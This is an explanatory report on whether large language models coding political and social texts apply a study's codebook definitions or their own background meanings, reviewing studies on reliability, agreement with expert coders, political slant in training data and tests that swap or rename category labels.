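# Whose framework do language models apply when they code political and social texts?

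## What does a coder bring to a text besides the codebook?

Coding, or annotation, means assigning a category or score from a fixed scheme to a text, a passage or a case. Political scientists code the sentences of party manifestos by policy area, newspaper reports by type of event and whole countries by how democratic they are, then count and compare the results. For a long time the coders were students, hired assistants or experts, and computers helped mainly by counting words or learning from examples people had already labelled. In recent years researchers have increasingly given this work to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can respond to instructions in ordinary language. The researcher describes the categories and supplies a text, and the model returns a label.

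The researcher chose that label's name, but the label might not have the researcher's meaning, because words such as "protest" and "left-wing" had many meanings before anyone defined them for a particular study.

### From concept to label

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe the problem in terms that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed in 2001. A background concept is the broad, unsettled set of meanings a word carries, and a systematized concept is the one precise meaning a study adopts. The researcher writes that precise meaning into a codebook, the document that defines each category and gives rules for deciding doubtful cases. Coders then apply it to produce labels.

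Separating these steps helps to distinguish criticisms of a dataset. Suppose a dataset gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when its long-dominant party lost the presidency. Rescoring Mexico would answer a critic who thinks the coders misapplied the dataset's definition, but not one who thinks a definition confined to elections leaves out too much of what democracy is. Coding with a language model adds another way to misapply a definition, because the model may return a label that fits the background concept well but the study's own definition badly.

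Even a good codebook leaves some interpretation to the coder. Nakamura and colleagues cite the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, who held that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities and that readers bring the meaning to them. On this view, two careful coders can disagree about a passage without either making a mistake.

### Two definitions of protest

Nearly everyone agrees on the core cases of protest. *Defining Protest and Protest Events*, which discusses how to count protests, gives the example of several hundred people holding "Black Lives Matter" signs while blocking an interstate highway. It breaks a protest down into a message, an actor and a form of action. Many events have only two of the three, and codebooks treat these edge cases differently.

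Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point to two projects that differ on what counts as a protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium records political gatherings in the United States. Under its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, an event qualifies if its purpose is to voice a grievance against a political target or to express support for one. Campaign rallies count if they are free and open to the public, and a single participant is enough. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events from news reports, limits its protest category to dissent. Under the usage notes in Parus Analytics' *14: Protest*, an online copy of that part of the codebook, any civilian action that supports its target belongs in a different category.

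According to the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024), the Consortium logged 83 rallies featuring Donald Trump in 2020 and another 37 in 2024 by that summer. Under CAMEO, these would not count as protests because they show support for a candidate. CAMEO does have a protest subcategory for labour strikes, which the Consortium stopped including in April 2023. A researcher who moved from the Consortium's data to CAMEO data would therefore lose the rallies and gain the strikes, though both would be labelled "protest" data. A third project's *MM codebook*, which covers protest against the state, also leaves out political rallies.

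A language model's training data presumably included all these usages. If the instruction is only "Is this a protest?", it doesn't specify which one to apply.

### What a coding prompt contains

The prompt is the written input to the model, and in careful work it includes the codebook. Halterman and Keith print a prompt for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. It opens by giving the model a role ("You're an expert political scientist") and telling it to read the definitions and choose the best label. Each category then has a name, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes, and examples that fit the category and examples that don't. The news report follows the categories, and the prompt ends with a reminder to answer with one of the allowed labels and nothing else.

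The report in their example describes schoolboys who demonstrated for the release of a detained student and got into scuffles and gunfire with the Rangers, a security force. Many newspaper readers would call that a riot, but the codebook defines a riot as a clash in which neither side is a state force, so the right label is "violent political demonstration".

The same codebook shows that written rules can leave a case unsettled. It defines a riot as a clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, yet in one of its examples an attack on two brothers over a land dispute counts as a riot because the motive was not political. The example doesn't fit the definition easily, so a coder who meets a similar case has to decide which to follow.

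Nakamura and colleagues built prompts with seven components for 14 published studies. Besides the role, definitions and rules, the prompts contain alternative names for the category, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and summaries of the original study and its data. In the prompt for a study of United Nations speeches, the category "climate security" covers passages that frame climate change as an international security threat. The rules list threats from rising seas as borderline when the speaker does not invoke security institutions, but give no label for them. The summary includes the study's finding that permanent members of the Security Council are more likely to use the security frame and small island states less likely. Anyone who codes from this prompt therefore knows the expected result before reading a speech. GPT-5.5 drafted the study-specific components, and the researchers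 checked them against the published articles.

### Reading tasks and recall tasks

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, classify coding tasks by whether the coder receives the material to be coded and by how much interpretation the task requires. In a reading task the model gets the text, while in a recall task it gets only a name or a short statement and answers from what it learned in training.

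| | Little interpretation | Much interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading task | Finding the time and place of a protest in a news report | Judging the political stance of a social media post |
| Recall task | Checking whether a factual statement is true | Rating how democratic a country is |

Their study belongs in the bottom right corner. It uses questions from V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions, for example by judging whether opposition parties are independent of the ruling regime. They prompt the model for scores "derived from your knowledge of this country". Because this is a recall task, a sceptic has no passage to check the scores against, as there would be in a reading task. That makes it much harder to tell whether the model misapplied a definition or has a gap or slant in what it learned.

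### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or repeated runs of the same coder, give the same labels to the same texts. Validity is the degree to which those labels capture the systematized concept. A rule that labels every article containing the word "protest" as a protest is perfectly reliable but not very valid, since it misses any march that the reporter called a rally. According to Nakamura and colleagues, mechanical rules raise reliability but lower validity, while holistic judgement tends to do the reverse. Two models trained on similar text could likewise produce matching labels because both apply a meaning of "protest" that differs from the codebook's.

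The usual measure of reliability in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with two coders, Meg and Owen, and ten items. Suppose the items are news reports, and each coder writes 1 for "protest" and 0 for anything else. Meg codes reports 2 and 9 as protests, while Owen codes reports 1, 2, 3 and 6 as protests.

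Meg and Owen disagree on reports 1, 3, 6 and 9, so observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 20 differ. The pool holds 14 zeros and 6 ones, so this probability is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. It is this low because random draws from the pool would agree almost as often as Meg and Owen do.

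The correction for chance matters most when a category is rare. If two coders each find five protests in 100 texts but have only one in common, they disagree on eight texts and agree on 92%. Of their 200 labels, 190 are zeros and 10 are ones, so expected disagreement is only about 0.095 and alpha is 0.16. If half of all the labels were ones, the same eight disagreements would give an alpha of 0.84. When the sample is also small, a single label can change alpha substantially. If one coder changes one label so that the two share a second protest, alpha rises from 0.16 to 0.33.

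Real data show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues had three human coders label 100 texts for each of their 14 studies. In the study that coded interviews with American diplomats for commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, yet alpha was 0.372. In all four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45. A low alpha of this kind means that most of the coders' agreement is on texts where the category is absent, and that the sample offers little evidence that they recognise the same cases when it is present. It does not prove that they were careless.

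F1 measures how well a coder's labels match a set of reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of assigned labels that are right and the share of true cases that the coder finds. In the example with 100 texts, if one coder's labels serve as the reference, one of the other coder's five labels is right, and that coder finds one of the five true cases. F1 is therefore 0.2, even though the coders agree on 92% of the texts.

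### What human coders bring

The three coders in that study were its authors, doctoral students trained in political science. They worked from the same codebooks without discussing hard cases, and their agreement still varied widely. Alpha was 0.869 for negative campaigning in short election messages and −0.022, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. For one category, whether Cold War advisers discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and coded the texts again, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the original disagreement, then, came from gaps in the instructions that each coder had filled differently.

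Experts also fill gaps in the codebook. Weidmann and colleagues report that about six V-Dem experts rate each indicator for each country. The standard deviation of their ratings averages around 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark and around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, on scales that typically span a few points. Political scientists have also argued over whether part of the recorded worldwide decline in democracy reflects the raters' outlook rather than events. Human coders like these have their own frameworks, however closely models agree with them.

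### Five sources of a framework

In this report, a framework is the assumptions that determine what counts as a case of a category. When a model codes the data, the framework can come from its original training text, later training for helpfulness and safety, the prompt, the analyst's choices, or the human labels used as a reference.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training text of three families of open models. They sampled documents and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents made up about 5% of the initial training text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.55 in the initial text and between 4.46 and 6.28 in the data for later training. The researchers also had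 the models respond to 239 policy statements in many wordings. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the training data at 0.88.

A correlation cannot show that the documents caused the stances. A pair of language models classified the documents, but in validation tests they missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so they probably did not create the imbalance. The study concerns the opinions that models express. A model that favours a generous welfare state may still code speeches about welfare correctly, and only a test of its labels can show whether it does.

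Ceron and colleagues found the correlation already in most base models, which have had no later training. *Value Drifts* (2025) puts more weight on that later training. In its example, a base model is neutral about immigration and the finished model is more supportive. The largest part of such changes came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, while the standard methods for training on human preferences changed little. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which tested three models on six tasks, gives more direct evidence about coding. All three softened strong judgements towards neutral in the task on political stance, but some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often. If that pattern is general, later training does not push every model's labels in one direction, and a correction that suits one model could make another worse.

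The prompt affects the coding through its definitions, examples and label names. Halterman and Keith designed several tests of how far models follow the definitions when the label names suggest something else. The analyst affects the coding earlier, by choosing between the Consortium's definition of protest and CAMEO's, and then by choosing a model and deciding how to treat unclear texts. Nakamura and colleagues warn, for instance, that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while making the measure less valid.

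Reference labels are the easiest source to overlook, because researchers often treat them as the truth. To check one of their classifiers, Ceron and colleagues had two people label the stance of 200 documents on policy issues. Their agreement, on another scale that corrects for chance, was 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. When people disagree as much as these two did on financial policy, someone has to choose one label per document before scoring a model. A high score then shows that the model reproduces the chosen reading, which may not be the codebook's.

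## How closely do models agree with expert coders, and what does that prove?

Early studies compared language models with crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli tested ChatGPT on four sets of texts. It labelled relevance, stance, topic and framing more accurately than the crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost per item, as Haman recounts in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026).

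In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (2025), GPT-4 classified up to 95% of texts correctly, measured against expert coding of tweets and news articles, though it did worse on the longer articles. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) had experts deliberate carefully to settle the right answers for a set of Spanish news articles, then gave the same articles to models and to other skilled coders. The models did better than the skilled coders, according to Esade's *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers*.

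Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, reported that GPT-4 beat experts at identifying politicians' parties from their tweets. Törnberg could check every answer because a politician's party is a matter of record. There is no such record for categories like "emotive" speeches or editorials about gun control, so researchers usually measure how far a model agrees with human coders.

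### Party manifestos and expert surveys

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for models as readers of whole documents. It estimates party positions from 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues: economic policy, social policy, immigration, European integration, the environment and decentralisation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a short English summary of what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or answered "NA" if a summary gave no position. This produced nine scores, and a second run with three scored examples in the prompt added nine more. The final estimate is the mean of up to 18 scores.

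Benoit and colleagues compared these estimates with surveys in which country specialists had placed the same parties on the same issues. On most issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. Experts disagree, so even an excellent model would fall short of 1. To find a realistic ceiling, they split each country's experts at random into two groups, correlated the groups' average scores and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical correlation was about 0.90, which suggests that the models matched the experts about as well as one group of experts matches another.

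That ceiling is probably a little low, because half a panel gives a noisier average than a full one. Two full panels would correlate at about 0.95 under the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction for this. The models come close to expert agreement but could still improve a little.

The scores were also stable, except on decentralisation. When the researchers repeated the work three months later with updated versions of the same models, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.96 to 0.98 on four issues, 0.92 on the environment and 0.69 on decentralisation. The averages from three open-weight models, which anyone can download, correlated with the original averages at about 0.95.

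Another test did not depend on agreement with experts. Most theories of coalition government predict that a coalition's joint programme will fall between the positions of its member parties. Across 23 coalition agreements, the models' estimates met this prediction significantly more often than estimates from hand-coded sentences did, except on decentralisation. This is useful evidence for anyone who accepts the theory. It doesn't quite support Benoit and colleagues' claim, in the headline of their summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, that models locate policy positions "better than experts", because the coalition test included no expert ratings and the main comparison used them as the standard.

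### Fourteen studies coded again

Benoit and colleagues compared averages of many scores, in which individual mistakes can cancel out. Nakamura and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing single labels. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added the study of climate security in United Nations speeches as a hard case, since the concept is specialised and probably rare in training data. For each study, 13 models and the three doctoral students used the same codebook to label the same 100 texts yes or no. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

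| | Seven tasks with higher human reliability | Seven tasks with lower human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and humans (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one human when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one human when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Spread among models when humans are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
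| Spread among models when humans are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

On the less reliable tasks, recent models agreed with the human coders slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. This can happen if each coder has quirks the others don't share, while the model's labels fall near the middle of theirs.

The table also shows that people and models have trouble with the same texts. Some of the fall in agreement on texts that divide people is unavoidable, since no label can match both sides. The spread among models is better evidence, because the models could still agree with one another on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues measure this spread as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all 13 agree and about 0.26 when they split 11 to 2. The models tended to split on the texts that divided the humans. The researchers conclude that people and recent models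 are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that an analyst who saw only the labels would find similar levels of agreement and similar patterns in which texts cause disagreement.

If unclear instructions cause much of the disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. In the study of Cold War advisers, a revised codebook raised the students' alpha to 0.64 and several recent models' alpha with the students to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The students may have improved partly because one of them had written the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is stronger evidence that clearer instructions reduce disagreement.

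The researchers also gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each from one study, half on which the models had agreed most and half on which they had agreed least. The crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, but they agreed with the students much less than the models did. This is strong evidence for choosing a recent model over untrained online workers.

### A benchmark with labels from models

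Haman reports even higher scores on ContentBench, a public test for models that code texts. The test begins with 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, each of which is sincere praise, genuine criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. The best of the 59 low-cost models Haman tested agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, reached about 80% on the half of the test in which the five categories are equally common, so studies that judged model coding by that generation of models are out of date.

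However, the reference labels came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 rather than human coders. Haman kept only the posts that all three models labelled the same way, and was the only person to check the final labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the posts. Models from OpenAI and Google, which make those two, earned seven of the ten best scores, although models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also passed 98%. Haman describes the results as agreement with a documented procedure on clear cases, and does not claim they show that models perform as well as trained coders.

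Even these clear cases require knowledge that the category names don't supply. One post gushes over a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness before an exam raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100, a barely statistically significant result. Only 11 of the 59 models chose the reference label, sarcastic criticism, while the rest took the post for sincere praise. Readers can recognize the sarcasm only if they know that researchers would consider such a result weak, so the label depends on professional norms that the three labelling models had evidently learned.

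### Who set the standard in the 14 studies?

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their human coders had no training on the tasks and no pilot round, and they expect that a trained team would have agreed more. Human alpha exceeded 0.7 on only three of the 14 tasks. Matching coders whose alpha is 0.28 is a weak standard, and on such tasks the result is as much evidence of a problem with the codebook as it is evidence that the model codes well.

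Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so GPT-5.5 had to draft new ones from the articles alone, and the researchers limited each definition and rule to ten words. In eight of the 14 studies, the original category came from a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, so there was often no earlier human definition to recover. With such short instructions, coders have to rely heavily on the ordinary meaning of the label. People and models that rely on the same ordinary meaning will agree, even if the original study measured something else.

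The researchers address part of this criticism in an appendix. In three of the studies, the original human coders labelled the same category, and the students disagreed with those coders no more than they disagreed among themselves. The researchers also tried detailed codebooks from three other projects. On sentences from British manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who reached 0.45 with one another. On the reports of political violence in Pakistan, the same two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the students reached only 0.46. The main result therefore does not depend on codebooks that GPT-5.5 helped write.

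Two specialists with doctorates also coded 20 texts each on climate security, and three did the same on fiscal policy. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% of the time on texts that divided the models, so the specialists also found the hard texts difficult.

The easy texts provide slight evidence in the other direction. On these texts, the models matched the students 96% of the time, but both groups matched the specialists only about 90% of the time. With ten easy texts per study, this could be chance, particularly as the specialists sometimes disagreed with each other. The same pattern would also appear if the students and models shared a lay reading that specialists don't entirely accept. A study of disagreement can't easily detect this kind of error, because a text looks clear when everyone misreads it in the same way.

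### Agreement for the wrong reason

Experts and models can agree closely and still share a large error. Benoit and colleagues point out that a party's true position is unobservable, so they can only compare expert estimates with model estimates. Suppose that true positions account for 60% of the variation in each set of estimates, party reputations unrelated to those positions account for 30%, and independent noise accounts for the remaining 10%. If the same reputations influence both sets, the experts and the models will correlate at 0.90, but each will correlate with the true positions at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. These shares are invented, but the observed correlation cannot rule them out.

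Benoit and colleagues tested one way that parties' reputations could affect their scores. They removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.99, so the names probably had little influence on the scoring. The test is weaker evidence about the method as a whole, because fewer than half of the summaries contained a name to remove, and the models that wrote the summaries had read the full manifestos. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries also tended to infer a position from the manifesto's general ideology, while Claude's and Gemini's more often left the position out.

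The researchers also used the experts' scores to guide some design choices. They dropped a translation step after it tended to lower the correlation with those scores, and they replaced an 11-point scale that had given worse results. These choices were sensible, but they may make the reported agreement somewhat higher than a researcher should expect on a new category with no expert scores to tune against.

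The models and the experts agree least on decentralisation, but this may be the issue on which the models' scores are most faithful to the text. Separate hand-coding of the manifestos' sentences confirms that almost every manifesto favours some decentralisation and almost none opposes it. The experts still spread the parties across the whole scale. The survey had asked them to use everything they knew about a party, so they could discount what it said in public. The experts seem to have measured what parties want, and the models what their manifestos say. A researcher has to decide which of these the study is about before treating either set of scores as the standard.

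Conversely, a model can ignore the text and still satisfy an informed checker. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three models on short texts about ordinary people who share a name with one of 995 public figures. Some texts gave no occupation, age or country, so the right answer under the instructions was "cannot determine". One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. Of its unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, all three followed the text.

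Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Public records would confirm them, and a human coder who recognised the name might well make the same inference. Random samples are also unlikely to include many texts that name a famous person but say almost nothing about them. A model can therefore agree less with knowledgeable people when it keeps to the text, as happened on decentralisation, than when it departs from the text.

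### Do human labels deserve priority?

Nakamura and colleagues reply that critics treat human labels as more authoritative than is justified. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. Scoring the model against human labels counts all three as model errors. When Halterman and Keith examined such mismatches by hand, they included a category for cases in which they disagreed with the original human label after rereading the text and the codebook.

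The standard also depends on who the annotators are. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the majority vote of human annotators as the reference label. This puts a classifier at a disadvantage if it sets a different threshold for hate speech, even if it applies that threshold consistently. The six annotators all lived in Germany and most were white, and the paper acknowledges that a more diverse panel might have set a different standard.

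Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, still require a "gold standard" sample, but say researchers can label it either by hand or with the newest and most capable model. Nakamura and colleagues cite Bisbee and Spirling's 2026 working paper, "What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard", among work that questions human labels as an error-free standard. Using the newest model is reasonable if the worry is that a cheaper model is less capable, but it offers little protection if both models learned the same meaning of a word, since the cheaper model would then score highly for repeating it.

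An example from their 2025 talk shows how hard it can be to say who is wrong. Earlier researchers had used GPT-4 to label social media posts as offensive or not, and its labels differed from the human ones on 20% of the posts. It missed 34% of the posts that people had called offensive and flagged 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling treat these differences as the model's errors. But the original prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining the word, as Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) note in *Validating LLMs in social science*. Without a definition, nobody can say whether GPT-4 or the human coders were right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends checking the error rate for each category separately. Here, the overall figure of 20% hides the higher rate of disagreement on the posts that people had called offensive, which mattered most.

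By contrast, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot assess a model's errors without a validation sample, and that seemingly harmless choices of model or prompt can then change a study's estimates dramatically. The two positions overlap in practice, since Nakamura and colleagues also want researchers to code a random sample by hand, though mainly to find faults in the codebook. They differ mainly over what to do when the model's labels don't match the hand-coded ones. Ludwig and colleagues would use the validation labels to correct the estimates, whereas Nakamura and colleagues would first try to repair the codebook and then report a range of results for any texts that remain ambiguous.

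When a model and a human coder disagree, the codebook sometimes settles which is right. Under the Pakistani codebook, for example, a model or person that labels a clash with a state security force a riot is wrong. When the rules allow two readings, the human's label is not more correct just because a human chose it.

This is an argument for better definitions, which are scarce. Desai and colleagues examined 50 uses of language models for measurement in 27 papers from leading social science journals. In 29 uses, researchers identified the concept only by a word or short phrase. In 39, they validated the results by comparing them with existing measurements of the same concept, usually human labels, and in eight they reported no validation. One comparison used only 50 of 68,000 posts.

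Desai and colleagues warn that researchers who check only for agreement risk "laundering past poor conceptualizations" into new data. They also see a difference between people and models that similar alphas would not reveal. Human coders may share an understanding because they trained in the same discipline or discussed the cases, and a critic can trace and dispute that understanding. A model's reading of an undefined word comes from an unknown mixture of sources. That is a good reason to want more evidence about models, although the students in the 14 studies held no discussions, so their understanding was also hard to trace.

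Desai and colleagues also suggest checking whether a measure can distinguish its concept from a closely related one. If a model codes survey answers for worries about neighbourhood safety, researchers can give it answers that complain about the neighbourhood without mentioning safety. Ordinary samples contain too few of these cases to show whether the model confuses the two concepts. Suppose a researcher adopts CAMEO's definition of protest, which covers only dissent, and draws 100 news reports. Thirty describe protests against something, three describe rallies for a candidate, and the rest describe neither. A model that applies the Crowd Counting Consortium's broader definition will get the three rallies wrong and everything else right. Its alpha with a coder who follows the codebook will be 0.93, higher than the students reached on any of the 14 tasks, even though it used the wrong definition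 throughout. If the human coder also used the broader definition, alpha would be 1.

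## Do models follow the codebook's definitions or their own?

Construct drift occurs when a label keeps its name but stops measuring what the codebook defines. For example, if a model applies a different definition of protest from the codebook's, the dataset's "protest" column reflects the model's definition instead.

Models have learned from an enormous amount of text how people use ordinary words like "protest" and "riot." When such a word appears in a prompt as a label, the model probably starts from this background concept, with all its usual associations, and the written definition adjusts the concept without fully replacing it. The model may then apply some of the definition's rules and miss others, especially those that go against ordinary usage.

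People make this mistake too, but they are more likely to notice a gap and ask about it. Halterman and Keith (2025) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that coders in a pilot round ask whether strikes count or how many people must be present, and the researcher has to decide. Models can "fail silently", returning plausible labels even when the prompt contains no definition. One of their examples is a news sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows. The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook includes protests in which the protesters are violent, while ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, excludes them. A model can label the sentence either way without indicating that the label depends on the definition.

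A category's name and its definition usually lead to the same label. To find out which one a model relies on, researchers have to change the codebook so that they lead to different labels.

### Halterman and Keith's tests

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests for *Codebook LLMs*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024, and ran them on open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These models are far behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

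Three of the tests check basic abilities. The model has to return only labels from the codebook, match a definition copied from it to the right label, and correctly label its examples. Three of the four models did well on these tests, but OLMo-7B did so badly that the researchers dropped it.

Another test reverses or shuffles the order of the categories. The definitions stay the same, so the labels should too, but every model changed some of its labels.

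The remaining tests need human labels for comparison. Halterman and Keith ran them on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, using the Pakistani codebook on political violence. In the "elephant" test, they added a note to a category saying it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the news report. Each model codes all four combinations of original and altered codebook and report, and should withdraw the label only when both are altered. A model that ignores the note still gets three of the four right, so a pass requires all four. Both models did poorly.

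A model might discount the elephant rule because it is absurd. But real codebooks contain many exclusions that look arbitrary to anyone who knows only the word's ordinary meaning, such as the Pakistani rule that a clash with the police is not a riot.

The last two tests change the category names. One replaces them with neutral codes such as LABEL_1 and keeps the definitions in place. The other swaps the names among the definitions, and the right answer is whichever name is now attached to the definition that fits. The models scored worse on both tests, which is evidence that they had been relying on the names. But they may have scored worse with neutral codes because it is harder to remember which of 12 arbitrary codes belongs to which definition in a long prompt. A person would probably make more mistakes too.

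Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook one at a time and measured Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports. F1 was highest, at 0.53, with the full codebook. Removing parts generally lowered it, but when only the label names and their one-sentence definitions were left, removing the definitions raised it.

They then read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers. One manifesto sentence supported more funding for education, and the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". The scoring rule took the first valid label, so the sentence counted as welfare, although the codebook's entry for that category "excludes education". Many people think of schools as part of the welfare state, so the answer fits the background concept but breaks the codebook's rule. In another case, the first sentence of a news report contained the word "rally", and the model chose the rally label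 for an event that matched the definition of a demonstration.

Besides drift, Mistral-7B, a small model, had trouble with the task itself, which was to choose one of 142 categories. In 45% of its sampled manifesto answers, it failed to follow the instruction to return a single valid label. The researchers attributed another 29% to mistakes of meaning or reasoning.

### A richer codebook for political events

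PLOVER, a scheme for coding what one political actor does to another, can place a hunger strike in three different categories. A dissident who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. An ordinary reader would connect all three with protest, so PLOVER is a demanding test of whether a model applies written rules.

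In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models sort 1,033 such events into 15 categories. They averaged F1 over the categories so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. With only the label names, the models' mean score was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a richer codebook with worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. These gains show that the models used the codebook's definitions and guidance.

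The models didn't use the codebook consistently, however. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the richer codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed on a subset of 312 events. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many labels became right as became wrong, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes. With the shorter codebook, 25.5% of the labels changed, so the extra guidance made the labels slightly more stable. This instability shows that something other than the definitions affected the labels, though it doesn't show that the models fell back on ordinary meanings.

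Scores were lower on the renaming tests. When each definition had a different category's name, F1 was 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the richer one. For example, the definition of a threat had the name AID, but the model still labeled a sentence about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree as THREATEN. When neutral codes replaced the names, F1 was 0.566 with the short codebook and 0.519 with the richer one. The richer codebook improved the ordinary score but not the score on either renaming test.

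He and colleagues caution that these tests do not isolate the effect of familiar names. They renamed the codebook entries but left the old names in the instructions and in some definitions. For example, the entry for requests still directed the reader to PROTEST for demands made through demonstrations. A low score could therefore result from contradictions in the prompt. All four models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no human coders took the same tests.

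An older program used hand-written statements and a decision tree based on the PLOVER rules. It checked which statements fitted the text and scored 0.824. The rules evidently contain information that the models did not get from reading them, and this score gives some idea of how much.

### Keeping the old meaning

The low scores in the swapping tests could mean that models kept the original meanings or that their answers became erratic. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by counting how often a model's answer matches the new definition, the original label or neither. They used three datasets prepared by Halterman and Keith, which cover protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos.

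Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten rearrangements. On the protest reports, 55.8% of its answers kept the original label and 10.8% followed the new definition. Picking at random from the eight labels would match the new definition about 12.5% of the time, so there is no sign that the definitions influenced its answers. On the Pakistani reports, the figures were 20.9% and 12.9%, but about 65% of the answers matched neither, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the old meaning.

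A smaller trial with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement included larger models:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: new definition | Llama-3-8B: original label | Llama-3.3-70B: new definition | Llama-3.3-70B: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 28.0% | 45.5% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 18.0% | 32.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 7.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

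The larger Llama gave more answers that matched either the label's original meaning or its new one, but most of the increase was in matches to the original. On the manifestos, it never followed the new definition. The exact percentages could easily change because the test used only one rearrangement, but they give little reason to think that using a larger model is enough to solve the problem.

Extra training doesn't seem to make models follow the codebook's definitions either, though it can improve their scores. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82 by training it further on human-coded examples. But when Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on each of the three datasets and then rearranged the definitions again, the models kept the original label more often than before training in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage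 points. They followed the new definitions more often in only one case, by 2 points. The training had mostly taught them to reproduce the old labels. If a research team later narrowed its definition of a riot, a model trained this way might well keep applying the old one.

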